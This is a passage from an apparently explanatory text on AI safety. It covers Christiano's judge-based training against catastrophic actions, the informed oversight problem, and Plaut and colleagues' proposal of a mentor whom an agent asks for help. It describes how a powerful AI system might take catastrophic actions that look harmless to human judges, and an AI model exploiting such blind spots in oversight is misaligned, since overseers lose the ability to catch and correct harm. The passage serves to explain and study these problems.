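The adviser in the code example can't find the right code but can tell whether a given code is right. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, proposed a model of learning in 2016 that shows that delayed harm can defeat that ability too. In it, a judge reads transcripts of what an agent observed and did, and marks those in which the agent made a catastrophically bad decision. The judge is available only during training, since a working agent can't wait for a review of each action. After training, a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

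The transcripts can be invented, so the agent can learn from catastrophes that have never happened, whereas the sepsis method needed records of real deaths. In principle, the trainers could run the agent in every possible environment, penalise each catastrophic transcript and repeat until none remained. There are far too many environments for that, so Christiano suggests training a second program to search for those in which the agent fails.

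This depends on the judge recognising a catastrophic decision. Christiano accepts that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. If the judge approved changing the Python version in the SafePred example, training would reinforce the action that triggers the harm.

Waiting to see what happens doesn't fully solve the problem either. Some environments end in disaster whatever the agent does, so a judge who looked only at outcomes would fail every possible agent in at least one environment. A fair judge has to decide whether the agent made a choice that could be known in advance to cause harm, which again requires recognising such choices.

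Christiano proposes that people and AI systems judge together, as a team more capable than the system they are judging. The team would also need a way to find out what the agent knows about its own action, which he calls the informed oversight problem. That would help if the agent foresaw damage that the team didn't, but not if neither knew that a billing program needed the old version of Python. The same limit applies to the suggestion that an agent which accepts correction would know enough to avoid catastrophes without special training.

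A mentor who demonstrates actions needs less insight than a judge who evaluates them. For example, a programmer who always creates a virtual environment protects the services that depend on the system's Python, even without knowing which services those are. An agent that copies this habit protects them too. If the agent proposed changing the system's Python version instead, it would find no similar situation in which the mentor had done so, and would ask for help. This protection is limited to what the mentor's habits cover, so it is weakest for tasks the mentor couldn't do alone.

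Plaut and colleagues would like agents to manage without a mentor where none is available, perhaps by learning from bad but survivable experiences, as people become more careful with food after food poisoning. But a delayed catastrophe may give no such warning before the action that triggers it. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that without one, people should perhaps not use an agent for that purpose.
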